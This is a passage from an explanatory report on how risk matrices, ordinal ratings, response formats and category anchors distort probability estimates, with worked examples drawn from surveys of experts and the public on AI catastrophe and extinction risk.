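This limits a matrix's ability to flag unlikely catastrophes. If the lowest likelihood band is "under 1%", a 0.9% chance of a million deaths cannot be red, although it amounts to 9,000 expected deaths. If the next band is 1–10%, a 3% chance of an AI catastrophe cannot be red either. An organisation could colour those cells red anyway, and that might be wise, but its colours would no longer reliably rank risks by size.

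Vatanpour and colleagues tested a matrix on 12 infections that patients in Canada could catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity had a correlation of −0.81, so the conditions for Cox's worst case were present. Range compression was severe, since the largest risk in the low category was a thousand times the smallest. But there were no reversals, because the infections rated medium were all larger risks than those rated low. The researchers produced a reversal only by adding invented data points based on a curve fitted to the real ones. They conclude that matrices should "inform, but not drive" decisions. Twelve infections are too few to establish how common reversals are, but they show that a negative correlation doesn't always cause them.

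### Matrices in the oil industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014), Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel examined 30 Society of Petroleum Engineers papers that each demonstrated a risk matrix and recommended matrices as best practice. Every paper broke at least one of Cox's rules. The papers also defined terms differently, with "frequent" meaning more than one event a year in one paper and more than one event in ten years in another.

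Thomas and colleagues take their main example from a trade magazine's guide to drilling. The example has three possible accidents, with six bands for probability and six for cost. Most of the 30 papers gave the worst band the highest number, but five gave it the lowest, so that the smallest score marks the top priority. Thomas and colleagues tried both ways of numbering the bands.

| Accident | Probability | Cost | Expected loss | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
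|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $3 million | $1.2 million | 20 (first) | 6 (second) |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $12.5 million | $1.25 million | 15 (second) | 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | $50 million | $2.5 million | 12 (third) | 5 (first) |

Reversing the labels moves the blowout from last place to first, although nobody's view of the risks has changed. The usual numbering ranks the risks in exactly the opposite order to expected loss. The gap is probably larger than the table suggests, because $50 million is only an assumed middle value for a top band that has no upper limit. A $20 million accident gets the same severity rating as a $50 billion one, which is roughly the scale of BP's losses from the Macondo blowout.

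The width of the bands also affects the ranking. Thomas and colleagues redrew the cost bands so that each one was a fixed multiple of the band below. With 1 as the worst label, the blowout ranked last when the multiple was 3 and first when it was 3.4, though neither multiple has a better scientific basis.

The way people use a scale can make range compression worse. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) reports that in Hubbard's own data, 75% of the answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. If most risks get one of two ratings, changing a risk's rating by one point can move it past much of the list. Hubbard and Evans make a broader case against ordinal scoring in *Problems with scoring methods and ordinal scales in risk assessment* (2010).

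Thomas and colleagues looked for the same habit in the six oil papers with enough data, and found that 83% of probability ratings fell between the ends of the scale, compared with only 52% of severity ratings. If answers were spread evenly across a five-point scale, 60% would fall in the middle three categories, so the severity figure doesn't suggest a bias towards the centre. The probability figure is stronger evidence of one, but the true probabilities may have been middling. Smith et al. (2009), in *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases*, also found that likelihood ratings in industry bunch towards the centre, and that severity ratings are systematically too high.

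### Averages and t-tests

Survey researchers often average ratings. They may then compare two groups with a t-test, which checks whether the groups' means differ by more than chance would explain. Both methods treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, surveyed every article in three psychology journals that mentioned "Likert" ratings, which are answers on an ordered scale such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the ratings as measurements with equal steps. Liddell and Kruschke demonstrate that this can produce false differences, hide real ones, and even put two groups in the wrong order.

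To see how the order can flip, suppose engineers and lawyers rate their concern about an AI risk from 1 to 5. Each person's concern lies on a continuous scale, which four thresholds divide into the five answers. The lawyers are slightly more concerned on average, but they disagree among themselves much more than the engineers do.

| | Engineers | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Answered 1 | 0.1% | 12.2% |
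| Answered 2 or less | 2.3% | 20.2% |
| Answered 3 or less | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Answered 4 or less | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| Mean rating | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The engineers have the higher mean rating because the scale stops at 5. An extremely worried lawyer can only give the same 5 as a fairly worried engineer, while the unworried lawyers' low ratings still reduce their group's mean.

An ordered-probit model infers the underlying scale from the answers. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual setup, in which concern follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve in each group and both groups have the same thresholds. The share of people below a threshold then shows how far the threshold is from the group's mean. For example, 15.9% of a normal curve lies more than one standard deviation below its mean. Since 15.9% of engineers answered 3 or less,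 the threshold between 3 and 4 must be one standard deviation below the engineers' mean.

The same calculation for every threshold gives −3, −2, −1 and 0 for the engineers and about −1.17, −0.83, −0.50 and −0.17 for the lawyers. Both groups have the same four thresholds, but these are one standard deviation apart for the engineers and only a third of one apart for the lawyers, so the lawyers' standard deviation must be three times as large. The top threshold is at the engineers' mean and about 0.17 of a lawyers' standard deviation below the lawyers' mean. The lawyers are therefore more concerned on average, by half an engineers' standard deviation.

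Real answers don't fit this neatly, so software has to estimate the thresholds, means and spreads together. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) wrote a tutorial on doing this in the programming language R.

A t-test on the same ratings would favour the engineers. It could also find a difference where there is none. If both groups were equally concerned on average and differed only in spread, the mean ratings would be 4.3 and 3.7, and a larger sample would make the false result look more certain. The problem also occurs with real data. In one example from *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, which uses ratings of two films, the usual analysis and the ordered-probit model strongly favour different films, and the ordered-probit model fits the ratings much better.

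The model assumes that lawyers and engineers have the same thresholds for each rating. If lawyers are more reluctant than engineers to use a 3 or a 4, that reluctance will appear in the results as a difference in concern. A version that also assumes equal spreads could miss the result in this example. The scale the model recovers is in standard deviations, not deaths or probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a thousand deaths from a million if both fall in the same band.

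Sometimes no single comparison of averages is adequate, even with a good model. Schnuerch and colleagues imagine asking 100 Marines and 100 students how often they feel sad. The students report more sadness on average, but 30 Marines and only 20 students answer "always". Someone looking for people in serious trouble would worry more about the Marines. Schnuerch and colleagues therefore recommend checking whether one group has the larger share of answers at or above every category. If it does, its mean will be higher whatever numbers we assign to the categories, as long as higher categories get higher numbers. The engineers and lawyers fail this check because more lawyers than engineers answered 5, but more lawyers also answered 1.

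Statisticians have argued about averaging ratings for nearly a century. According to *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), some still defend it for scales that combine several questions, but researchers largely agree that it is wrong for single questions. Liddell and Kruschke found that combining several questions does not reduce the errors that averaging causes. Most risk ratings come from single questions, so their means deserve caution, including the mean severity scores in MIT's Delphi study.

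### When a rating is good enough

Talbot accepts Cox's criticisms but thinks they miss what matrices are for. An organisation with a long list of risks has to decide which ones need attention first, and a risk's exact rank matters little as long as it is near the top. Categories also suit rules that attach a fixed action to each level, such as regulators' and AI companies' risk tiers.

This defence works when the risks differ by much more than the width of a band and everyone is rating the same thing. Talbot says a topic like "climate change" is too vague to rate, and a good description names the source of the danger, the event, what it would damage and the consequence. The defence fails when an organisation uses the scores to divide up a budget, or when many small risks add up. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard that recommends matrices, and even it states that no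 particular number of low risks makes a medium one.

Talbot also says that the discussion a matrix provokes is sometimes more useful than the rating. In his example, a team rates the risk that someone will slip on water from a leaking kitchen pipe as "unlikely", then checks the records, finds more than seven incidents in ten years, and raises the rating. Talbot would call a plumber whatever the rating, because the repair is cheap. Even Thomas and colleagues allow that a matrix may be better than nothing if it gets people talking. But the benefit comes from checking the records and hearing other people's reasons, and a team could do both while estimating a probability.

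Practitioners often say that matrices communicate well, and some said so to Bratvold when he presented his criticisms at a conference, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. Experiments give this claim limited support. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments with 2,699 people, in which a matrix was not always better than a short text. People using one common kind of matrix got only 7 of 18 risk comparisons right, according to a leaflet from the Winton Centre, the Cambridge group behind the research. People also preferred to move a risk from one colour to another even when that was not the best choice, and highly numerate people were the most likely to do this.

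Sutherland and colleagues found that a simple change of labels helped people understand their matrix. Each likelihood band stood for chances five times higher than the band below, and people understood the matrix better when the labels were 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5. A matrix is therefore easier to understand when its labels reflect the real distances between bands, but labelling it this way requires knowing those distances.

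Ratings also take little effort, so more people can answer more questions. This makes them well suited to a first pass through a long list, with numeric probabilities reserved for the risks rated near the top. Ratings may save less effort than they seem to, since the Dutch oncologists gave a probability every 18 to 24 seconds once they had a suitable scale. Adding respondents also can't make up for a rating band that is too wide.

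A category with a numeric range can also represent a rater's uncertainty more accurately than a single number. Someone who can only say "between 1% and 10%" can tick a band marked "1–10%" instead of inventing a figure. But the band has to match her uncertainty. If she believes the chance is between 0.5% and 5%, a border at 1% forces her to choose a band arbitrarily, and her choice could change the colour of the cell in a risk matrix.

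## How much does the way of asking for a number change the number?

Numeric probabilities avoid the vagueness of words and the wide bands of ratings, but the number people give still depends on the form of the question. In one survey, a group of people put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 2%, then at 1 in 30 million when the question took a different form.

### Fifty-fifty and round numbers

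People who answer "50%" may mean that two outcomes are equally likely, as with a coin toss, or, when the question is unfamiliar, only that they don't know. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin drew attention to the second meaning in *Fifty–Fifty = 50%?* (1999). Surveys that ask for a percentage often get far more answers of 50 than of 40 or 60, an excess psychologists call the fifty-fifty blip. It appeared even when a large US survey asked teenagers for their chance of dying within a year.

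When an event is unlikely, people who answer 50% because they have no idea can badly distort the average. Suppose 90 people think the chance of an AI catastrophe is 3%, and another ten have no idea and write 50%. The mean is 7.7%, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from the ten people with no opinion. The median is still 3%, which is one reason survey researchers prefer it for questions like this.

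Some changes to the question can reduce how often people answer 50 because they are unsure. Bruine de Bruin and colleagues found in 2000 that fewer people answered 50 when they had a printed scale from 0% to 100% than when they had to come up with a number unaided. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, told respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not. But a respondent with no opinion still has to enter a number, so researchers can ask people who answered 50 whether they meant equal chances or were unsure.

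People also round their answers. In a 2010 paper, Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari studied the percentages that older Americans gave in a long-running national survey. Most were multiples of 5, although people gave more precise answers near the ends of the scale, such as 1% or 98%. Rounding 43% to 45% hardly matters, but rounding a 3% chance of catastrophe to 5% raises the estimate by two-thirds.

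Many answers in the Expert Survey on Progress in AI cluster at 5%. AI Impacts calculated what the median chance of extinction or a similar disaster would be if the least concerned researchers had dropped out or skipped the question. Even in the worst case, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median. The clustering also means that opinion could shift somewhat from one year to the next without changing the median.

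### Room for small numbers

The options on a response scale can influence even experts' estimates. Paul Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians to read about psychiatric patients and judge how likely each patient was to harm someone. Clinicians whose scale had more options for small probabilities gave lower estimates. The difference persisted when clinicians judged frequencies (how many patients out of 100) instead of probabilities, and when they had first been taught how to make such judgments.

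A likely explanation is that people without an exact number in mind look to the scale for guidance. If half of the options are below 10%, such answers seem normal, and a clinician who thinks violence is "unlikely" will pick one of them. If the scale goes up in steps of 10 percentage points, the lowest option above zero is already 10%. (Partition dependence, the tendency to spread probability evenly over the categories on offer, is a close relative.)

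Even a scale with few markings can affect the estimates people give. Van der Gaag and colleagues first asked oncologists to mark several related probabilities on a single horizontal line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The oncologists were uncomfortable with how little guidance the line gave. They also seemed to space their marks to look neat, so one estimate could depend on where the others already were. The researchers later settled on a vertical scale with words and numbers.

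### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The most striking evidence comes from a public survey that accompanied the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The organisers asked 912 college graduates for percentages on some of the risks that the tournament's experts and superforecasters had judged. The graduates' median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These answers were similar to those of the tournament's participants, whose medians were 1% and 0.38% for superforecasters and 6% and 3% for experts.

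The researchers then went back to the same people with a different question. It began with ten examples of events and their probabilities, including:

- a coin landing tails (1 in 2)
- dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000)
- a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million)

People then filled in X in "a 1-in-X chance" for each risk.

| Risk by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X | First answer divided by second |
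|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

In the first set of answers, extinction caused by AI is 6,000 times as likely as a person's death by lightning, but in the second it is only a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president. Few people would accept both comparisons if they saw them side by side.

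The response format and the examples changed at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would take two more groups: one that saw the examples and answered in percentages, and one that answered in the 1-in-X format without examples. People were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the list of rare events as a hint that their first answers had been too high.

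The format could matter by itself. A box for a number from 0 to 100 may lead people to give whole numbers, and someone who wanted to express 1 in 30 million would have to type 0.0000033. In the 1-in-X format, she can make the chance ten times smaller by adding a zero. People also generally see "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023). A respondent who wants a number that matches her feeling of low risk may therefore choose a smaller chance in the 1-in-X format. Slovic and colleagues likewise got lower average estimates from frequency scales than from percentage scales. But it would be surprising if such differences in feeling accounted for a factor of 600,000.

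Some people may also have misread the format. In a 1-in-X answer, a larger number means a smaller chance, and Schneider and colleagues warn that readers sometimes think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A very worried respondent could have typed a huge X to express a huge risk. This can't be the main explanation unless a large share of college graduates made the same mistake, but even a modest number of these answers would lower the median.

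There is better evidence that the examples mattered. Ezra Karger is the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he describes a follow-up in which his team removed the least likely examples from the list. Several people then chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger suggests that they may have had little idea how likely extinction is, or may have chosen the bottom of the list to convey that it is extremely unlikely. In either case, their answers depended on where the list ended.

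This looks like anchoring, in which people's estimates stay close to a number they have just seen. But the first question may also have had an anchor. In everyday life, percentages mostly describe events such as elections and rain, whose chances are between about 5% and 95%, while "one in a million" is a stock phrase for the very unlikely. So the experiment doesn't show that 2% was a distorted answer and 1 in 30 million the real one.

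The medians also don't show how many people changed their answers. If 51 people say 5% and 50 say 1%, the median is 5%. If the 50 and one of the others then switch to 1 in 30 million, the median becomes 1 in 30 million, although 50 people still say 5%. Real answers are more spread out than this, and Karger says that people changed their answers a lot. But a change of nearly six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in the median does not mean that the typical person's answer changed by that much.

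### Would experts' answers fall too?

The tournament's experts answered in percentages, as did the thousands of AI researchers in the Expert Survey. If the public's answer was 2% because of how the question was asked, the same may be true of the experts' 3% and the researchers' 5%. Karger says the public's answers should give pause to anyone who treats the tournament's figures as correct. The effect would matter even if experts were less easily swayed than the public. If a new question lowered the experts' median by a factor of 100, far less than the public's 600,000, it would fall from 3% to 0.03%.

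Experts who had already settled on a number should be harder to sway. The tournament gave participants four months to argue, and Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views. The AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, a far smaller change than the public's. The experts' estimates evidently rested on more than a passing impression. But they gave percentages throughout, so the discussion did not test whether the format affects the estimates.

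For extinction caused by AI by 2030, the AI experts' median was 0.02% and the superforecasters' was 0.0001%. Both groups were willing to type decimals when they thought a risk was tiny, so the experts probably did not write 3% for 2100 just because smaller numbers did not occur to them. They could have entered a lower number, though their 3% could still be too high or could shift with the examples people are shown.

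AI Impacts defends the Expert Survey against the same suspicion in its FAQ, under the heading "When people say '5%' do they mean a much smaller chance?" It first argues that someone whose real estimate is 0.0001%, but who feels she should enter a whole number, would naturally round to 0% or 1%, and that it is hard to see how she would get to 5%. It adds that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for much smaller chances, but that correcting them would not change a median of 5%.

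That is right about people who round a precise estimate, and it fits Manski and Molinari's finding that people use fine steps near zero. It doesn't cover people who begin with a feeling and look for a number to express it. Karger recounts an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that she had to be an optimist about AI causing human extinction. Asked whether that meant a zero chance, she answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." Khan seems to have chosen 15% because it sounded low to her, not because she was rounding up from one in a million.

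People also overestimate small quantities that researchers can check. *Some notes on probability judgement* (2025) reproduces data from the polling company YouGov, which asked people how common various groups are. The median guess was 28% for atheists and 24% for gay and lesbian people, and the true figure for each was 3%. This shows that people who answer in percentages can greatly overestimate something rare, and AI Impacts' argument about rounding doesn't address this error. It doesn't show that the respondents privately believed lower numbers than they reported, because they may have sincerely believed their guesses. AI researchers would probably do better, since they work with numbers every day.

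AI Impacts' second argument is that many researchers gave answers well above 5%. If 5% means less than 1%, then 10% might mean less than 2%, and it is unclear what 50% would mean. It would be strange if everyone who gave these higher answers was trying to express a tiny chance. An answer of 50% is weak evidence here because it may only mean "I don't know", but answers of 10%, 20% or 30% are harder to explain that way.

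This argument gives better support to the claim that many researchers see a substantial risk than to the median. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the 2023 respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Taking the 38% figure, if the other 62% all really meant one in a million, the median would also be one in a million, but 38% would still see a chance of at least 10%.

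AI Impacts also says that the effect is extreme and surprising and that, to its knowledge, researchers have observed it only once. Caution about the size is reasonable, since no similar experiment is known to have moved answers by a factor of 600,000. The direction is less surprising, because Slovic and colleagues had already shown that experienced clinicians give lower estimates when a scale has more room for small numbers. The Expert Survey's own checks can't show whether the answer format changes the estimates, because its several versions of the extinction question differ in wording and time horizon but all ask for a percentage.

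AI Impacts' last argument is that if examples of rare events caused a lasting drop in people's estimates, those who think a lot about AI risk should give lower estimates, because they will have come across such examples. Instead, researchers who had given "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher numbers than the rest. This counts against the idea that 5% is just a hasty first reaction. But people who are already worried about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, which would raise the average in that group. Someone can also read about AI for years without comparing extinction with a rare event such as a lightning strike.

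AI Impacts is right that a lower answer is not automatically a better one. Nobody knows the true chance of extinction, so neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million has been shown to be accurate. The obvious next step is to ask experts the same follow-up question as the public. In the interview Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried this with experts or superforecasters. Until someone does, the experiment gives good reason to distrust the public's percentages for very unlikely events, and weaker reason to distrust the experts'.

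### Asking for a date or for a probability

The wording of a question can also change forecasts of when something will happen. The Expert Survey asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues put this to researchers in two ways, which should yield the same information:

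- **Fixed years:** What is the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years?
- **Fixed probabilities:** In how many years will the chance reach 10%, 50% and 90%?

Each respondent got one version at random and kept it throughout the survey. Either version produces three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 20% within 10 years, 40% within 20 and 75% within 50. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three pairs, which gave them a probability for every year, and then averaged the curves.

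In the 2023 survey, the average curve reached 50% after 34 years for people who had the fixed-years version and after 17 years for people who had the fixed-probabilities version. The same kind of gap had appeared in 2016 and 2022. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the combined forecast for a 50% chance moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. That change got much attention, but it is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two versions.

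Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight in the combined forecast. A survey that used only one version would have produced a noticeably different headline forecast. Comparisons between years are safer, because both surveys used the same mixture. Even the version that produced longer forecasts had a result of 34 years in 2023, which was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

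The reason for the gap is uncertain. Respondents may again be taking the numbers in the question as a guide. Someone who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may assume that 50 years is a reasonable period for such a development and give high probabilities only near the end of it. Someone who has to supply the years herself gets no such hint, but she has to name a date by which she is 90% sure the development will have happened, and she may choose one that is too early because she cannot easily picture the distant future. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* also gave some respondents fixed dates and others fixed probabilities, so that its results would not depend on a single version of the question.

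Here the two versions differ by a factor of two, compared with 600,000 for the public's estimates of extinction. Most people can tell whether they mean 17 years or 34, but few have practice telling one in ten thousand from one in ten million.

### Logarithmic scales and known rare events

On an ordinary percentage scale, all chances below 1% fall in the first hundredth of the line. A logarithmic scale gives the same space to every factor of ten, so the distance from 10% to 1% is the same as the distance from 1% to 0.1%. *The Improbability Scale* proposes a logarithmic scale for public use, on which an event with probability p gets the value −log₁₀(p). This value is 0 for an event that is certain and rises by 1 for each tenfold drop in probability.

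| Event | Value on the Improbability Scale |
|---|---|
| Rolling a 7 with two dice | 0.8 |
| 3% chance of an AI catastrophe | 1.5 |
| Being struck by lightning within a given year | 5.4 |
| Being dealt a royal flush in five cards | 5.8 |
| 1-in-30-million chance of extinction caused by AI | 7.5 |
| Winning the Powerball lottery jackpot | 8.1 |

The values for the two AI risks follow from the formula, and the others come from the proposal. The hope is that people will remember the values of events that mean something to them and use those values for comparison.

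The scale also affects how large a disagreement looks. During the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction caused by AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. In percentage points, the gap more than halved, from 5.5 to about 2.6. On the Improbability Scale, it shrank only from 1.1 to 0.9, because the experts' estimate was twelve times the superforecasters' at the start and still about eight times at the end. The gap in percentage points matters for calculating expected deaths, but the ratio may be more useful for judging whether the two groups see the world in a similar way.

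A logarithmic scale makes small answers easier to give, but it doesn't guarantee that they are right. If it runs from certainty down to one in a billion, the midpoint is about 1 in 32,000. A respondent who has no idea and picks the middle will give a tiny probability, whereas on a percentage scale she would have given 50%. The lower end of the scale matters too, as Karger's respondents showed when they chose the lowest example on the list. A logarithmic scale also squeezes high probabilities together. If each step is a factor of ten, 50% and 90% are only a quarter of a step apart. Using the logarithm of the odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) would spread out the probabilities at both ends, but few people have ever seen such a scale.

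In 2000, the medical researcher Steven Woloshin and colleagues introduced a compromise, a percentage scale with a magnifying glass drawn over the range from 0% to 1%, which was spread out logarithmically. In later experiments, students who used this scale gave lower estimates for rare events than students who used an ordinary one. Lower estimates are an improvement if people would otherwise overestimate those events, as they often do, but nobody can say whether they are an improvement for AI catastrophe.

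Comparing a risk with known rare events is the other main remedy, and it can raise an estimate as well as lower it. In their interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely a person in the United States is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. Karger then told her that the chance of being killed by lightning is about 1 in 300,000. She thought deaths from stings were probably more common than that, so she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000. The answer, according to Karger, is around 1 in 50,000. The comparison helped because she had some sense of how the two risks compared, and the lightning figure gave her a number to start from.

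One success in an interview is weak evidence, and Karger says he doesn't know whether examples improve forecasts on average. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods for low-probability forecasts as one of five topics for the institute's research. In 2024 Pavel Atanasov was leading a large experiment on the question, and the first few hundred participants were more accurate with some ways of asking than with others. Karger cautioned that this might not hold up as more people took part.

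Such experiments use questions with known answers, such as how often lightning kills people, so that researchers can see which method brings people closest to the truth. That method may not work as well for AI catastrophe, which has no record to check answers against. Karger suggests moving toward such questions gradually. The chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now, for instance, depends partly on past records and partly on unknown changes in technology. If a method still works as the records become less relevant, researchers have more reason to trust it where no records exist.

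Researchers could measure how much a survey's examples affect the answers by giving one random group a list that ends at 1 in 1,000 and another a list that ends at 1 in 10 million, then reporting both medians. They could also show respondents their answers in more than one form before they confirm them, as Schneider and colleagues recommend for communicating risks to the public. Someone who types 2% for extinction caused by AI would then see that this is 1 in 50, or 6,000 times the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and could decide whether they meant it.

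## How have preset categories shaped surveys of AI experts?

Most surveys of AI experts ask each question in only one form, using categories that the researchers chose in advance, and the choice can affect the headline results. In MIT's Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge 24 risks, from toxic content to AI that pursues its own goals, by spreading 100 points over five levels of severity. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

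That result is for a "business as usual" scenario, in which governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. The experts also judged a "pragmatic mitigations" scenario, with cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that scenario, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous AI capabilities (12%), weapons and cyberattacks (12%), environmental harm (12%), inequality (11%) and the centralization of power (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

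### What counts as a catastrophe

Each severity level came with descriptions, called anchors, for ten kinds of harm. Three of them were:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
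| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

On this scale, a 20% chance of catastrophe could therefore include a much smaller chance of a million deaths, since much of the 20% could come from expected financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that two experts may have imagined different ways of reaching the same level.

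The anchors for a single level may also differ in severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The top level's money anchor has the opposite problem of being too low. That level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death. The level below starts at about 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. So an expert who follows the anchors has to value a life a tenth as much at the top level as at the one below.

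The experts' written comments show how easily financial losses can reach the top level. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even though this could happen in a future that is good overall. Another put the threshold at $20 billion a year, apparently by spreading $100 billion over five years, and wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed it. Another reasonable reading of "catastrophic" is a single disastrous event, and someone who read it that way might give a catastrophe from fraud a very low probability.

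The money scale also has a gap. "Severe" ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion loss fits neither level. "Catastrophic" originally began at $10 billion, but the six experts who tested the survey said this was too low because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion. They decided against adding a sixth level to fill the gap because it would have made the task harder without adding enough precision.

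One participant asked where to put losses that fall in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". An expert who sees a 10% chance of a $50 billion loss could assign that 10% to either category, so she might report a 10% chance of catastrophe or none.

Saeri and colleagues caution that small changes in the anchors could move individual risks across the 10% line, which they use only as a reference point for comparing risks. Some estimates are also too imprecise to place above or below it. The estimated chance of catastrophe from false information is 12.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. The estimates for environmental harm come from only 34 experts.

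The number of risks above the line also depends on how the researchers divided up the subject. An AI system helping someone make a biological weapon would plausibly belong under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so a single imagined disaster can raise the figures for several risks. This makes the 18 figures hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all 18 described the same event, the chance would be 10%. The experts did not estimate the combined chance.

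Participants in earlier forecasting tournaments gave much lower probabilities for an AI catastrophe by 2030, from 0.01% to 0.35%. Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference to their own more lenient definition of catastrophe, since the comparable threshold in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament was about 800 million deaths. The definition probably explains much of the difference, but the tournament also had different participants and a different response format, so the definition's exact effect is unknown.

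### Three risks with the same average

These are the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual, along with their chances of catastrophe:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
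| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. It ties with two other risks for first place on mean severity, but its chance of catastrophe is about five percentage points lower than theirs, so its other outcomes must be slightly worse. Without the top severity level, the average severity is about 3.19 for competitive dynamics and 3.08 for dangerous capabilities.

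The ranking of risks can also depend on the measure used. Competitive dynamics ranks above power centralization on mean severity but below it on the chance of catastrophe, although the intervals overlap too much for either ranking to be certain. The measures differ more when false information is compared with dangerous capabilities. Its mean severity is only 0.05 lower, but its chance of catastrophe is about 40% lower.

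If each expert had ticked a single level, much of this information would have been lost. Someone who thought "substantial" harm was the most likely outcome would have ticked 3 whether she gave catastrophe a 2% or a 20% chance.

### The pull toward equal shares

The number of categories can affect how people divide their points, an effect called partition dependence. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (Fox and Clemen, 2005) argues that this happens because people typically start by giving every category the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

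A question can have this effect even without a list of categories. In 2003 Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. This wording suggests two possibilities, yes and no, with an equal share of 50% each. They asked others an equivalent question, the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven possibilities with an equal share of one in seven, or 14%. Over three questions of this type, 49% of the answers to the second wording were exactly the equal share it suggested, while only 19% of the answers to the first wording were that same number.

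The effect also appeared when people had some relevant information. In another of their experiments, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a choice among all the applicants.

These experiments were small, and the one about the job had 73 people. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of the original studies with 603 Americans. They again found partition dependence in most of the probability questions, including the one about the job, but the effects were weaker. They found no consistent support for it in one of the other questions or in an experiment where people chose between bets.

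A simple formula describes the pull:

p = λ/n + (1 − λ)p*

Here p is the probability a person reports, p* is the probability she would report without the bias, and n is the number of categories. Lambda (λ) is the strength of the bias, from 0 (none) to 1 (she gives every category the same probability). Clemen and Ulu use a model of this general form in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, where a judgment combines the support for an event with a prior belief that all the categories are equally likely.

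Suppose λ is 0.3 and an expert believes the chance of catastrophe is 1%. With five categories, she would report 0.3/5 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 6.7%.

| Categories, one of them "catastrophic" | Equal share | What she reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 20% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.7% |

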